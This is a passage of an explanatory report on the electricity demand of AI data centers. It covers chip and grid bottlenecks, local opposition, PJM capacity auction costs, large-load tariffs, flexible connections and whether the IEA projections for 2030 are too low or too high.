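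"Power" can mean several things in these statements. Nadella was talking about finished buildings with a working electricity supply. A country can have enough power stations but lack the lines to carry their electricity to a new site, and O'Sullivan argues that delivery is the main problem now. More power stations would do little for the empty sites in Santa Clara if the local network could not carry the electricity.

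Waiting times support the claim that power is the tighter limit. A buyer can get memory in one to two years but may wait five to ten for a grid connection. Some developers have also chosen to generate electricity on site despite the higher cost, which would make little sense if they could connect to the grid quickly.

But waiting times alone cannot settle the question, because developers can apply for power years before they need it. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts in January 2026 that he had asked large cloud companies about electricity. He said they told him that they had planned for it five or six years earlier and that their bottleneck was TSMC's chips. Wei has an interest in saying that demand for those chips is high, but what he described could well be true of a company with several sites already connected.

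Prices are better evidence, and they point to chips rather than power as the main constraint. If a lack of power had left large numbers of AI chips unused, buyers would have cut their orders and memory would have become cheaper. Instead, memory prices rose tenfold and manufacturers' inventories nearly ran out. The market value of chip manufacturers also kept growing after October 2025, when growth stopped for cloud companies and chip designers. Some buyers may have hoarded chips, which would raise prices without a real shortage, but hoarding is expensive because the equipment loses a fifth of its value each year.

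Both claims can be right. Chip production is probably the larger limit on how much AI capacity the world can add before 2028, while power has more effect on where companies build it and which of them open first. Power could become the tighter limit worldwide after 2028, when new memory factories will be running but many power lines and turbines ordered in 2026 will still be years away.

The main obstacle also differs by region. In the United States, companies can buy the best chips, and the grid is usually the harder problem, particularly in Northern Virginia. China builds power stations and power lines much faster, but American export controls have restricted its access to the most advanced AI chips since 2022. Money and demand also matter there. Senior Chinese officials, including the president, have warned against overinvestment, and developers have canceled many projects.

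Europe is in a similar position to the United States, but with less margin for planned projects to fail. The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. The IEA puts the EU's planned projects at 2.3 times its present capacity, so developers would have to build about 87% of them to triple it. Grid companies expect a far smaller share of the projects in a typical queue to be built. In the Gulf, gas is plentiful, but buyers need American permission to import chips, and the war has made data centers there a target.

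### Local opposition

Residents have stopped or slowed a growing number of data centers, mostly in the United States. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks disputes over them, found that opponents blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, a figure the IEA cites. Data Center Watch's previous count was $64 billion for the roughly ten months to March 2025. Heatmap Pro, a data service, counted at least 25 projects that developers canceled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. The projects canceled in 2025 would have had at least 4.7 GW of capacity in total.

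The dollar figures are hard to convert into lost capacity. The $98 billion represents about 2 GW at Bank of America's prices if it includes chips, but it could represent 9 GW if it covers only buildings and their equipment. The count also combines blocked projects with delayed ones, many of which may still open.

The 4.7 GW canceled in 2025 is a better measure. The United States would add roughly 11 GW a year if it got half of the worldwide growth the IEA expects, so the cancellations equaled about two fifths of a year's additions. They reduce growth by less than that, because developers have planned far more projects than they can equip, and a canceled project often frees chips for a site elsewhere. In October 2025, Microsoft dropped a plan for a data center in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the area.

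Residents give several reasons for opposing data centers:

- **Electricity bills:** they fear having to pay for power stations and lines that serve the new site.
- **Water:** many sites cool their equipment by evaporating water, sometimes in regions that are short of it.
- **Noise:** cooling fans run day and night, and operators regularly test their diesel generators.
- **Land:** a large campus can replace hundreds of acres of farmland or woods and may need new power lines nearby.

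Water use depends heavily on the type of cooling. The 100 MW site in the earlier example uses about 0.37 TWh a year for computing. If it evaporated 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, a commonly used industry average, it would need about 1.8 million liters a day, roughly what 6,000 Americans use at home. It would need more on hot days, when local supplies are most strained. Closed-loop systems, which reuse the same water, need very little but often use more electricity.

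Developers have changed some projects in response to local opposition. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected Project Blue, a large data center that would have used the city's water. The developer continued the project outside the city's control with an air-cooled design. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay its full electricity costs, return more water than it uses and stop asking for local property tax breaks.

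Supporters mostly point to tax revenue and construction jobs. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, estimates that they bring in $26 of tax for every dollar of public services they use, because they hold expensive, taxable equipment and add no children to the schools. The tax argument is strong there but much weaker in places that offer large tax exemptions to attract a project. A site costing billions also often creates no more than a few hundred permanent jobs.

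Some governments have stopped approving new data centers for a fixed period or until officials write new rules. Singapore paused new data centers in 2019 and has since invited applications for 200 MW of additional capacity. Amsterdam stopped approvals for about a year, starting in 2019. Several American counties, including Coweta and Douglas in Georgia, adopted short moratoria in 2025, and in early 2026 New York legislators proposed a three-year statewide pause.

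A short moratorium may barely delay a data center's opening. If a developer can keep its place in a five-year connection queue while a county spends six months rewriting its rules, the project loses no time. A permanent ban or a three-year statewide pause would matter much more, though some developers would move to other states.

The IEA calls social acceptability "a growing issue" and thinks it will depend on whether people see benefits from AI, including in the places that host data centers. It also warns that developers could lose tax exemptions and other government support because of opposition. Losing these may have a larger effect than local campaigns, because a change in a state's tax law applies to every new project there, while a local campaign usually stops only one.

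### How the limits enter the projection

The IEA's projection accounts for chip shortages fairly directly, because the server shipments it starts from already reflect how much memory and packaging the industry expects to produce. Accounting for grid delays and local opposition takes more judgment. The IEA considers energy bottlenecks in its central case and varies them in other cases. Its highest case, Lift-Off, assumes that manufacturers expand and grid connection times fall, while its Headwinds Case assumes that local constraints and electricity supply problems delay construction.

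According to O'Sullivan, the November Outlook projects 120 GW of new data center capacity by the end of the decade, more than three quarters of it for AI servers. That is 7% more than the 112 GW in April's central case, and projected electricity use rose by about the same percentage. The AI share would be at least 90 GW, or 18 GW a year. The memory limit of about 25 GW a year also has to cover servers that replace old machines, so it leaves only a little room above the projection and rules out a much faster expansion in the next year or two.

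The limits hold the projection far below the plans in connection queues, but it is much closer to Omdia's list of planned commercial projects, which the agency also uses. If developers built every project on that list, the sector's capacity would "at least double", and the central case has capacity doubling by 2030. For projects on a list like Omdia's, the limits probably affect when they open more than whether they open.

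A six-month delay would lower data center electricity use in 2030 from the projected 1,000 TWh to about 930 TWh, assuming steady growth from 485 TWh.

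## Grid upgrades and who pays for them

Grid companies usually borrow the money for new lines and substations and recover it from all their customers over many years. A data center that needs an upgrade can therefore raise or lower other people's electricity bills, depending mainly on how much power it ends up using and how long it stays.

### What grids need by 2035

The European Union's grids could need about $120 billion of investment a year through 2040, according to *European Union Grid Investment Could Reach $120 Billion Annually* (Kizhakedath, 2026), an article on the November Outlook. A large part of the work is connecting clean sources, which would supply 90% of the EU's electricity by 2035.

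According to the IEA, annual grid investment worldwide has to rise by about 50% by 2030, from $400 billion today. A steady rise to $600 billion would mean spending about $2.6 trillion from 2026 through 2030. If spending then stayed at $600 billion a year, the total from 2026 through 2035 would be about $5.6 trillion.

The IEA estimated in 2023 that the world would have to build or replace 80 million km of power lines by 2040, about as much as the whole existing grid. At an even pace, about 55 million km of that would be due by 2035. The estimate assumed that countries meet their climate goals, so the Stated Policies Scenario should require less. Much of the work is replacing old lines. The European Commission says about 40% of Europe's local distribution grids are more than 40 years old, and they would need rebuilding even without new data centers.

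Data centers probably cause less than a tenth of the world's grid spending. They account for about 9% of the growth in electricity demand to 2030, and 9% of the $2.6 trillion in grid spending is about $230 billion. Their part would be only about $50 billion if today's $400 billion a year mostly serves other purposes and data centers cause 9% of the increase above that level. The IEA estimates that powering data centers through 2030 will require $500 billion to $1 trillion of investment, presumably including power stations, out of about $18 trillion for the whole energy sector. Data centers' share of grid spending is much higher in the United States, where they cause around half of demand growth, and higher still in the areas where they cluster.

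### How a new customer changes other people's bills

Paying off power stations and networks accounts for around 40% to 60% of the cost of an electricity system, according to the IEA. These costs hardly change with the amount of electricity people use in a given year, so each customer's share depends on how many others are paying. A simple version of the network charge is:

**charge per megawatt = yearly network costs ÷ combined peak demand of all customers**

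Suppose a utility's network costs $500 million a year and its customers' demand peaks at 4,000 MW. Each megawatt of peak demand costs them $125,000 a year, so a household that adds 2 kW to the peak pays $250 a year. A developer then signs a contract for 500 MW, and the utility spends $500 million on an upgrade to serve the new load. The upgrade adds $50 million a year to the utility's costs, which it recovers from all its customers.

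| What the data center does | Charge per MW | Data center pays | Other customers pay | Household pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | $125,000 | – | $500 million | $250 |
| Draws all 500 MW | $122,200 | $61 million | $489 million | $244 |
| Draws half, 250 MW | $129,400 | $32 million | $518 million | $259 |
| Leaves | $137,500 | $0 | $550 million | $275 |

Other customers gain if the data center uses more than 400 MW, or 80% of its contract, and lose if it uses less. At full use, the upgrade costs $100,000 a year for each new megawatt, compared with $125,000 for each megawatt on the old network. At half use, the upgrade costs $200,000 a year for each new megawatt in use.

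At 7% interest, payments of $50 million a year would pay off the upgrade in about 18 years. If the data center left after five years, about $414 million would still be unpaid, and the remaining customers would owe it unless another large customer took over the connection.

A data center could realistically use only half the power it contracted for. The IEA distinguishes a site's load factor, which is its average draw divided by its own highest draw, from its utilization, which is how much of its contracted power it uses. Data centers typically have load factors of 75% to 90%, based on figures from large British sites. This is good for a grid because the equipment serving them is rarely idle. But many data centers take years to draw close to their contracted power, or never do. A site that contracts for 500 MW and runs steadily at 250 MW raises other people's bills despite its high load factor.

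Connection charges can move the risk to the data center. A "shallow" charge covers only the line from the site to the nearest suitable point on the grid, and a "deep" charge also covers upgrades further away. With a deep charge, the developer in the example would pay the $500 million itself, and other customers would owe nothing if it left. But the first developer may pay for a substation that later ones share, which gives each developer a reason to wait for another to connect first.

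A new customer also affects the cost of generating electricity. When demand rises faster than supply, older and more expensive power stations run more often, and they set the wholesale price for everyone.

### Prices up to 2024

Household electricity prices rose faster than general inflation in the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea between January 2019 and December 2025. Data centers add to electricity demand, but the IEA found only a weak relationship between demand growth and price changes in American states, EU countries and three Asian markets from 2019 to 2024. Many European countries had large price increases while demand was flat or falling. American states where demand grew more generally did not have larger price increases.

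The comparison does not control for fuel prices, taxes or subsidies, and state averages can hide increases near a cluster of data centers. High prices also make people use less electricity, which could hide an effect of electricity use on prices. Still, an earlier study of American states by Wiser and colleagues (2025) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which examined several causes together, found that growth in demand had tended to lower average prices in recent years by spreading fixed costs.

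Virginia's legislative research commission, JLARC, concluded in 2024 that the state's existing data centers were paying the cost of serving them. The consultancy E3 found in 2025 that the Amazon data centers it examined paid their utilities more than they cost to serve, though Amazon commissioned that study. But JLARC also estimated that growth in demand, mostly from data centers, could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040, before inflation.

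These findings are good evidence that a large new customer can lower bills. They are much weaker evidence about a grid that is short of generating capacity, because they mostly describe years when the United States had capacity to spare.

### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM Interconnection, the largest American grid operator, serves more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., including Northern Virginia. It has run short of capacity, which it buys in addition to electricity. Capacity is a commitment by a power station to be available when the grid needs it, or by a customer to cut their use. PJM normally holds an auction three years before the capacity is needed, sets the amount to buy from its forecast of peak demand, and pays every successful seller the same price.

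That price rose more than elevenfold in four auctions, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026).

| Year of supply, from June | Price per megawatt per day |
|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (price cap) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (price cap) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (price cap) |

In the latest auction, in July 2026, PJM bought 138,318 MW of capacity for $16.4 billion. If a household needed 2 kilowatts of capacity and its supplier paid the auction price, the rise from $28.92 to $325 would add about $18 a month. Many suppliers don't pay that price on all their capacity. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) says the $16.4 billion is not the total cost to customers, because some utilities own power stations or have long-term contracts.

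Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that watches PJM's market for abuses, estimates what the auctions would have cost without data centers. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told the trade publication Utility Dive that the company attributes to data centers $6.3 billion (38%) of the latest auction's total and $29.4 billion (46%) of the $63.6 billion total from the last four auctions. A PJM spokesman replied "Their numbers are their numbers" when Industrial Info Resources asked about the estimate.

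The monitor's annual figure has fallen from about $9.3 billion in the first of the four auctions only because the price cap limits how far data centers can push up the total. According to another Utility Dive article, the monitor estimates that the auction for 2027/28 would have cost $9.9 billion more without the cap, or about $26 billion in all.

The calculation removes every data center from the forecast, including those that have run for years. Removing any other large group of customers, such as everyone with air conditioning, would also make the auction much cheaper. So the 38% is how much less customers would pay if data centers did not exist, which is different from data centers' share of responsibility for the cost. Growth in demand is better evidence of their responsibility. PJM's peak forecast for 2027/28 was about 5,250 MW higher than its forecast for the year before, and data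 centers accounted for nearly 5,100 MW of the increase, according to PJM (2025).

Supply problems also raised the price. The IEA cites long waits to connect new power stations and a rule change that gave gas plants less credit for reliability. It also warns that PJM's demand forecasts may count the same data center more than once. Monitoring Analytics has criticized the auction's design as untested and too sensitive to the assumptions in PJM's model.

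The July auction drew only 525 MW of new and expanded generation, or 0.4% of what PJM bought, even though high capacity prices should attract new power stations. Nearly all the money goes to existing suppliers. New Jersey's investigators think investors are holding back because they don't know how many data centers will open or how PJM will change its rules. The auction left PJM 6.8 GW below its reliability target. PJM will probably still meet demand, but with a higher risk of blackouts.

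The effect on bills is smaller than the auction prices suggest because capacity made up only about 16% of PJM's wholesale costs in 2025. Energy made up 60%, according to the monitor's annual study (Utility Dive, 2026). Total costs rose by $23.5 billion that year to $67 billion. Those shares and growth rates imply that energy accounted for nearly $14 billion of the increase and capacity for about $8 billion. Data centers also contributed to the higher energy costs, as did fuel prices. According to Energy Central, PJM expected its 2026/27 auction to raise some customers' bills by 1.5% to 5%, on top of the much larger price jump the year before.

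Texas has even more planned data centers than PJM, yet traders there do not expect a lasting rise in prices. The IEA found that in March 2026, prices on contracts for electricity delivered up to 2030 were roughly flat, apart from seasonal swings. Texas has no capacity market, and developers have been adding solar farms, wind farms and batteries quickly. Few contracts are traded several years ahead, so their prices are a rough guide. Even so, the contrast suggests that how quickly a grid can add supply matters at least as much for prices as the number of data centers.

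### Large-load tariffs

In the 500 MW example, other customers lost money when the data center used less than 80% of its contracted capacity or left. A large-load tariff, a set of special terms for very large customers, deals with both cases by making the customer pay for most of its contracted capacity whether or not it uses the power.

Ohio's regulator approved one of the first tariffs for data centers in July 2025, for the utility AEP Ohio. New data centers above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of their contracted power for up to 12 years, including an initial ramp-up period. They must also show that they can pay, and they owe a fee if they cancel. After the tariff took effect, the utility's list of proposed data centers shrank from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Most of the requests that dropped out were probably speculative, although some developers may have moved to states with easier terms.

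With an 85% minimum, the data center in the example would pay for at least 425 MW. Even if half the site stayed empty, other customers would pay about $497 million a year, slightly less than before the data center arrived. The length of the contract protects them less, because about $230 million of the upgrade would still be unpaid if the data center left after 12 years.

Virginia's version takes effect in January 2027 and applies to Dominion customers above 25 MW with load factors over 75%. They must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of their contracted grid capacity and 60% of their contracted generation. The lower minimum for generation leaves more risk with other customers, because a power station costs far more than most grid upgrades. However, a utility can sell a station's spare output more easily than it can reuse a substation.

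Few American states have required data centers to pay their full costs. Georgia legislators considered a ban on passing data center costs to other customers but settled for more flexible protections, according to the IEA. In Canada, Hydro-Québec has proposed charging data centers above 5 MW about twice what other large customers pay, which is closer to rationing cheap hydropower than to recovering costs.

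### Texas's 2025 law

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025, and its utility commission has been writing the detailed rules since. The law requires new customers of 75 MW or more to pay at least $100,000 for the grid company's study, show that they control their site, and disclose whether they have similar requests elsewhere in the state that could replace this one. The disclosure rule addresses duplicate requests more directly than a fee does, but it does not cover requests in other states.

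Large customers that connect after 2025 must also let the grid operator cut their power in an emergency before it cuts off homes. The operator can ask them to switch to backup generators when supplies are tight.

The law also ordered a review of how Texas divides the cost of its high-voltage lines. Large customers' charges depend on how much power they draw during the peak 15-minute period in each of the four summer months. A data center operator that predicts those periods and switches to its own generators can avoid most of the charge, although it uses the lines for the rest of the year. The total cost of the lines does not fall, so other customers pay the difference.

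### Federal rules

American states regulate retail electricity and local connections, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states. A data center that connects directly to the transmission network does not fit clearly under either. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to consider one national rule for large customers. The Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* notes that FERC had never claimed authority over connections for retail customers. Several states would probably have challenged such a rule in court.

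On 18 June 2026, FERC instead issued separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates. Most of Texas is outside its authority. Operators whose rules had no special provisions for large customers had 60 days to justify those rules, and every operator had 30 days to report on how it would secure enough power stations. American Action Forum (2026), a conservative policy group, argues that these narrower orders are more likely to survive a legal challenge.

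The orders cover four subjects, according to T&D World's *FERC Orders “Aggressive Targeted Action” to Speed Power to Support Data Centers*: stopping costs from shifting to other customers, data centers that share a site with a power station, new services for customers that can cut their use, and faster studies. The 60-day reply period ended in mid-August. FERC then had to judge the replies and approve any new rules, so the orders had probably not changed anyone's bill by late 2026.

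An earlier FERC order to PJM, in December 2025, addressed data centers that share a site with a power plant. A developer can connect a data center behind the meter of an existing nuclear plant and get power quickly without a new line. But the plant's output then no longer reaches other customers, who have to replace it with more expensive power. The IEA warns about this and about a less obvious problem, which arises when a data center builds its own generators and draws less from the grid. If its network charges fall with its grid use, other customers pay more for lines that the site still relies on as a backup.

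### European approaches

European regulators mostly put data centers in the same tariff class as other customers of their size and use connection terms to limit the risk to other customers. In Germany, a large new customer pays for its direct connection and may also owe a contribution for each unit of capacity it reserves, which discourages oversized requests. The German regulator is reviewing the whole tariff system. Ireland charges only for the direct connection but requires new sites to match their demand with generation or batteries. In Britain, Ofgem has proposed a commitment fee that would apply before a site opens. None of these is directly equivalent to Ohio's minimum payment, which keeps protecting other customers after the site is running.

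A German factory and a German data center with the same demand pay the same charges, which is easier to defend as fair than a special rate. But the tariff was designed for factories that build once and stay for decades, and a data center may fill slowly or lose its tenant.

### Who should carry the risk

Consumer advocates argue that households can't choose whether to take this risk. A data center company decides how much power to request and whether to stay. If the utility builds for a site that never fills, the company loses little, and other customers pay for decades. Customers have already paid for sites that don't exist yet through the capacity auctions, because PJM buys for the demand it forecasts. The July auction will keep bills high through May 2029, according to *Continued High PJM Prices Show Need to Better Manage Data Center Load*, a statement by the American environmental group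 NRDC.

Bowring wants PJM to take data centers out of the main auction. They would contract directly with new power stations or buy through a separate auction with 15-year contracts. On 4 March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases, but Bowring says they cannot keep that promise under PJM's current rules. His objection is reasonable, because a company can pay for its own substation but has no way to refund millions of other customers for the higher capacity price its demand causes.

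In July, PJM's board was preparing a milder plan that included a one-time auction to buy extra capacity, which it had hoped to hold in September. The plan also included a system called "connect and manage", under which a data center without its own supply could connect but would be among the first to lose power in a shortage.

Utilities reply that they have a legal duty to serve customers and cannot wait until demand is certain, because lines take far longer to build than data centers. They also argue that growth is the best chance in decades to spread the cost of replacing old equipment, as the first case in the 500 MW example shows. Their argument is sound where contracts guarantee the payments. But American utilities earn a regulated profit on what they build, so they gain from an upgrade even if the data center uses less power than planned. Regulators therefore have good reason to check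 utilities' demand forecasts.

Data center developers say that they already pay for the service they use, that they use power steadily, and that a tariff for their industry alone discriminates against them. A steel mill of the same size requires the same grid upgrade. The discrimination objection is fair when a rate applies only to data centers, but Virginia's covers any customer with the same size and load factor. Minimum payments are also unlikely to drive serious projects away. Electricity is only about 5% of the yearly cost of an AI data center, so a company that expects to use the power loses very little by promising to pay for 85% of it.

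Minimum payments deal reasonably well with the cost of grid upgrades. They do much less to limit the price of capacity and energy, which rises for everyone when demand outruns supply, even if every data center pays its bill in full. Only more supply or lower peak demand would reduce that price.

### Flexible connections

A data center with a flexible, or "non-firm", connection gets power sooner by agreeing to cut its draw during the grid's busiest hours. If new data centers could cut their draw for 0.1% to 1% of the hours in a year, existing electricity systems would have room for all the capacity the IEA expects through 2035.

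A data center can draw less power from the grid by running on batteries or generators, reducing its cooling for a short time, or delaying computing work or sending it to another region. Operators can usually pause the training of an AI model for an hour, but a customer waiting for a chatbot's answer will notice a delay.

Delaying or reducing computing is the hardest option. A colocation company often doesn't know what its tenants' servers are doing, so it can't tell which jobs could wait. Many operators must also pay their customers penalties if service is interrupted. The computing equipment in a 100 MW site costs about $760 million a year, so shutting it all down for 1% of the year would waste about $7.6 million.

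Leaving that site's finished building empty for a year while it waits for a firm connection costs about $108 million at a 10% return, as much as 14 years of such shutdowns. The IEA therefore expects more operators to agree to cut their use in return for a faster connection than in return for payment, and that seems right.

Flexibility would also help with PJM's shortage. If about 7 GW of data centers agreed to have their power cut first when supply is short, PJM would not have to buy capacity for them, and its 6.8 GW shortfall would disappear on paper.

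### The Duke University study

The best-known estimate of this potential is *Rethinking Load Growth*, which Norris and colleagues at Duke University published in February 2025. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that cover about 95% of American peak demand. They added a hypothetical customer with a constant draw to each area, and cut that draw whenever total demand would have exceeded the area's earlier seasonal peak. They then calculated how large the customer could be if it lost no more than a given share of its yearly electricity.

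| Share of the new customers' yearly electricity lost | New demand the grids could accept | Hours a year with some cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | About 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | About 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | About 366 |

A loss of 0.25% equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. Because the loss is spread over 85 hours, the average cut is about a quarter of the customer's draw, and a typical cut lasts less than two hours. In nearly 90% of the affected hours, at least half of the new demand could keep running.

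The IEA projects that American data centers' annual electricity use will rise by about 200 TWh by 2030, which is an average additional draw of 23 GW. The 76 GW of spare capacity is more than three times that, so the study's conclusion would hold even if much of that capacity were unusable.

Much of the grid's estimated spare capacity may not be usable by new data centers. The researchers presented their result as a first estimate and left out bottlenecks within each area, so a region can have plenty of spare capacity while the substation next to a data center has none. They also assumed that power stations that run at the peak are available all year, but many close for maintenance in spring and autumn, when demand is low. Spare capacity is also not always where developers want to build. PJM could accept about 18 GW of new demand if those users cut their consumption by 0.5% over the year,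 but Dominion, one utility within PJM, reported 47 GW of planned data centers.

The study examines whether grids could supply the electricity, but not at what price. A constant 76 GW would use 666 TWh a year, about a sixth of American consumption. Power stations that are now idle most of the time would have to run far more, and they are usually the most expensive to operate. Flexible data centers could therefore avoid most of the cost of new lines and still raise wholesale prices.

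### Trials since the study

In May 2025, the startup Emerald AI tested software that slows or pauses less urgent jobs on a cluster of 256 Nvidia chips in an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Arizona. The cluster cut its power by 25% for three hours during a period of high demand, while the most important jobs kept to their agreed speed. That is close to the average cut in the Duke study's mildest case, and it lasted longer than a typical cut would. But the chips drew a few hundred kilowatts at most, less than a thousandth of what an average AI factory draws, and the company that ran the test also sells the software.

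Google has used the method in normal operation. It reduced the electricity used by its AI computing during three periods of grid stress in Nebraska in 2024, and in August 2025 it signed agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to do the same. Google controls both the buildings and most of the work done in them, so it avoids the problem that colocation companies have with their tenants.

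A site would need batteries or generators as well as software to meet the Duke study's conditions, because in about a tenth of the affected hours the cut is more than half of the new demand. Many data centers already have diesel generators for blackouts, but US air pollution permits often limit how long they can run at other times. Batteries avoid that problem, and many AI sites will need some anyway to smooth the swings in their power use. Covering half of a 100 MW site's draw for two hours would take 100 MWh of batteries, which would cost perhaps $30 million, less than 1% of the price of the site.

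## Whether the projection is too low or too high

The projection assumes that growth in data centers' electricity use will slow only slightly, from 17% in 2025 to an average of 15.6% a year through 2030.

### How much AI growth has to slow

The slowdown is much sharper for AI-focused data centers. Their electricity use rose by 50% in 2025, but in the IEA's April figures it triples by 2030, or about 25% a year. If these sites account for three quarters of the growth in the November projection, their use rises by about 28% a year, while growth at conventional sites increases from 5% to 6% in 2025 to about 7% or 8% a year.

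The total in 2030 therefore depends heavily on how fast AI growth slows. In the table, AI-focused sites start at 155 TWh in 2025 and grow by another 50% in 2026. Conventional sites start at 330 TWh and grow by 5.5% a year.

| Growth of AI-focused sites after 2026 | AI-focused sites, 2030 | All data centers, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 50% a year | 1,180 TWh | 1,610 TWh |
| Falls by 5 points a year, to 30% in 2030 | 830 TWh | 1,260 TWh |
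| Falls by 10 points a year, to 10% in 2030 | 560 TWh | 990 TWh |
| Drops to 10% at once | 340 TWh | 770 TWh |

The November projection is close to the third row. Reaching the second row would take about 30 GW of additional AI servers in 2029 and 35 GW in 2030, assuming the Base Case's utilization and overheads. Memory makers can support at most about 25 GW a year through 2027, so this would require new memory factories. Reaching the first row would take more than 70 GW in 2030 alone, which is very hard to imagine.

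### The case that it is too low

The estimate of 26% growth in 2026 that IANS reported comes from the business research firm Gartner. In June, Gartner (2026) forecast that data centers would use 565 TWh in 2026, 702 TWh in 2027 and over 1,200 TWh in 2030. Seven months earlier, Gartner (2025) had forecast 980 TWh for 2030. Gartner's estimate for 2025 hardly changed, so the increase comes from faster expected growth, about 22% a year instead of 17%.

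Gartner starts from a lower 2025 figure than the IEA. If the IEA's 485 TWh grew as fast as Gartner expects, data centers would use about 1,300 TWh in 2030.

Gartner and the IEA roughly agree on how much electricity AI used in 2025. Gartner estimates that AI servers used 95 TWh, or about 147 TWh with a proportional share of cooling and other infrastructure, and the IEA's figures imply 140 to 155 TWh for AI-focused sites. But Gartner expects faster growth. Its figure for AI servers rises by 84% in both 2025 and 2026 and by 48% in 2027. On that path, AI servers and their share of infrastructure would use about 395 TWh in 2027 and would probably pass the IEA's 2030 figure of 465 TWh in 2028.

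Chip sales also point to fast growth. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Computing power grows faster than electricity use because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. If efficiency improves by 30% to 40% a year, the power needs of newly sold chips grow by about 80% to 90% a year. The growth at AI-focused sites in 2025 would have taken roughly 10 GW of new servers. If new servers' power needs grew at the same pace as those of newly sold chips, they would reach 18 GW in 2026 and 33 GW in 2027. The 2027 figure is above the memory limit, so the trend could continue for about another year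 before it ran into the shortage.

The conversion from chip sales to electricity use is rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its power figures on each chip's rated maximum, and a data center typically draws about twice as much power as its chips do. Most of its sales estimates have a 90% confidence interval that spans a factor of about two. It counts chips when they are ready to install, so some chips sold in late 2026 will not use electricity until 2027.

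Epoch AI also found that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity grew faster because newer chips are especially good at this work. Electricity use did not grow 4.6-fold, so the electricity needed for each unit of agent work must have fallen considerably. The 4.6-fold figure is better evidence of how much work AI companies expect from agents than of how much power they will need.

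Use of AI is rising quickly. Epoch AI's overview *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that about 1 billion people used ChatGPT each week by June 2026, 20 times as many as in 2023. Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling, both faster than the world's total computing capacity is growing. The companies can do this for a while by taking a larger share of the total, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that sustaining this growth would eventually require faster construction overall.

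Ostrovsky estimates that American AI data centers could demand 100 GW by 2030 if present trends continue. At 48% utilization they would use 420 TWh a year, about as much as the IEA's figures imply for all American data centers, including conventional ones. At 80% they would use 700 TWh.

Gartner's forecast looks physically possible through 2027. A year's supply of memory is enough for 25 GW of AI servers, which would add about 136 TWh a year to electricity use. Gartner expects increases of 118 TWh in 2026 and 137 TWh in 2027, which would leave almost no new servers to replace old ones. After 2027, Gartner's forecast rises by about 166 TWh a year. That would take around 31 GW of additional AI servers each year, about 50% more than the IEA expects manufacturers to ship in 2030.

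It is also not quite clear whether Gartner thinks the 1,200 TWh will be available. It says the grid will not be able to meet the demands of future data center construction. If so, its figure may be closer to what companies will want to use than to what they will get.

### The case that it is too high

The projection for conventional servers looks more likely to be too high than the one for AI, although critics who think the total is too high usually start with AI. *Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of the IEA's 2025 study, projects that electricity use by conventional servers will grow by 9% a year to 2030. Gartner puts the growth at about 1% in 2025 and 2026 and 2.4% in 2027. If electricity use at conventional sites grew by 2% a year, it would reach about 365 TWh in 2030 instead of 480, and the April projection would fall from 945 to about 830 TWh.

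The comparison is imperfect because Gartner counts servers and the IEA's conventional sites contain some AI servers. AI could also increase the work of conventional servers. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* explains that an agent may search databases, run programs and check its own results during a task, and that much of this happens on conventional equipment. Still, a rise from 1% to 9% would be large, and Gartner's figures for the next two years show nothing like it.

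Financing is one reason the projection may be too high. The combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. After that, they can keep increasing their spending only by borrowing, issuing shares or drawing on savings.

Growth in chip sales has to slow well before 2030 because it would become too expensive to sustain. Epoch AI puts capital expenditure on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. If the computing power sold continued to grow 2.5-fold a year and chips did 40% more work per dollar each year, spending would have to rise by almost 80% a year. It would reach about $10 trillion in 2030, three times what the world now invests in energy. Extending the current growth in chip sales to the end of the decade will therefore overestimate electricity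 use.

That argument rules out the most extreme forecasts but doesn't show that 1,000 TWh is too high, because the IEA's projection already assumes growth slows. A much lower total would require a sudden drop in demand for AI or in investors' willingness to pay for it. In the fourth row of the table above, AI-focused sites grow by only 10% a year after 2026, and data centers use about 770 TWh in 2030.

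Demand could fall short of the projection. Koomey and Masanet note in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that many assessments assume AI will spread throughout the economy, which is only one possible future. Businesses may not earn enough from AI, may worry about its accuracy, or may find that small, specialized models do most of what they need. The growth in users and revenue by 2026 makes the first possibility look less likely than it did in 2025, but revenue still has to grow a great deal to cover the cost of the equipment companies have ordered.

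Canceled projects are weaker evidence that the projection is too high. Their chips usually go to other sites, so cancellations reduce worldwide electricity use only if they happen faster than other sites can take the equipment. That is unlikely before 2028 because far more projects are planned than manufacturers can supply.

### Forecasts that failed

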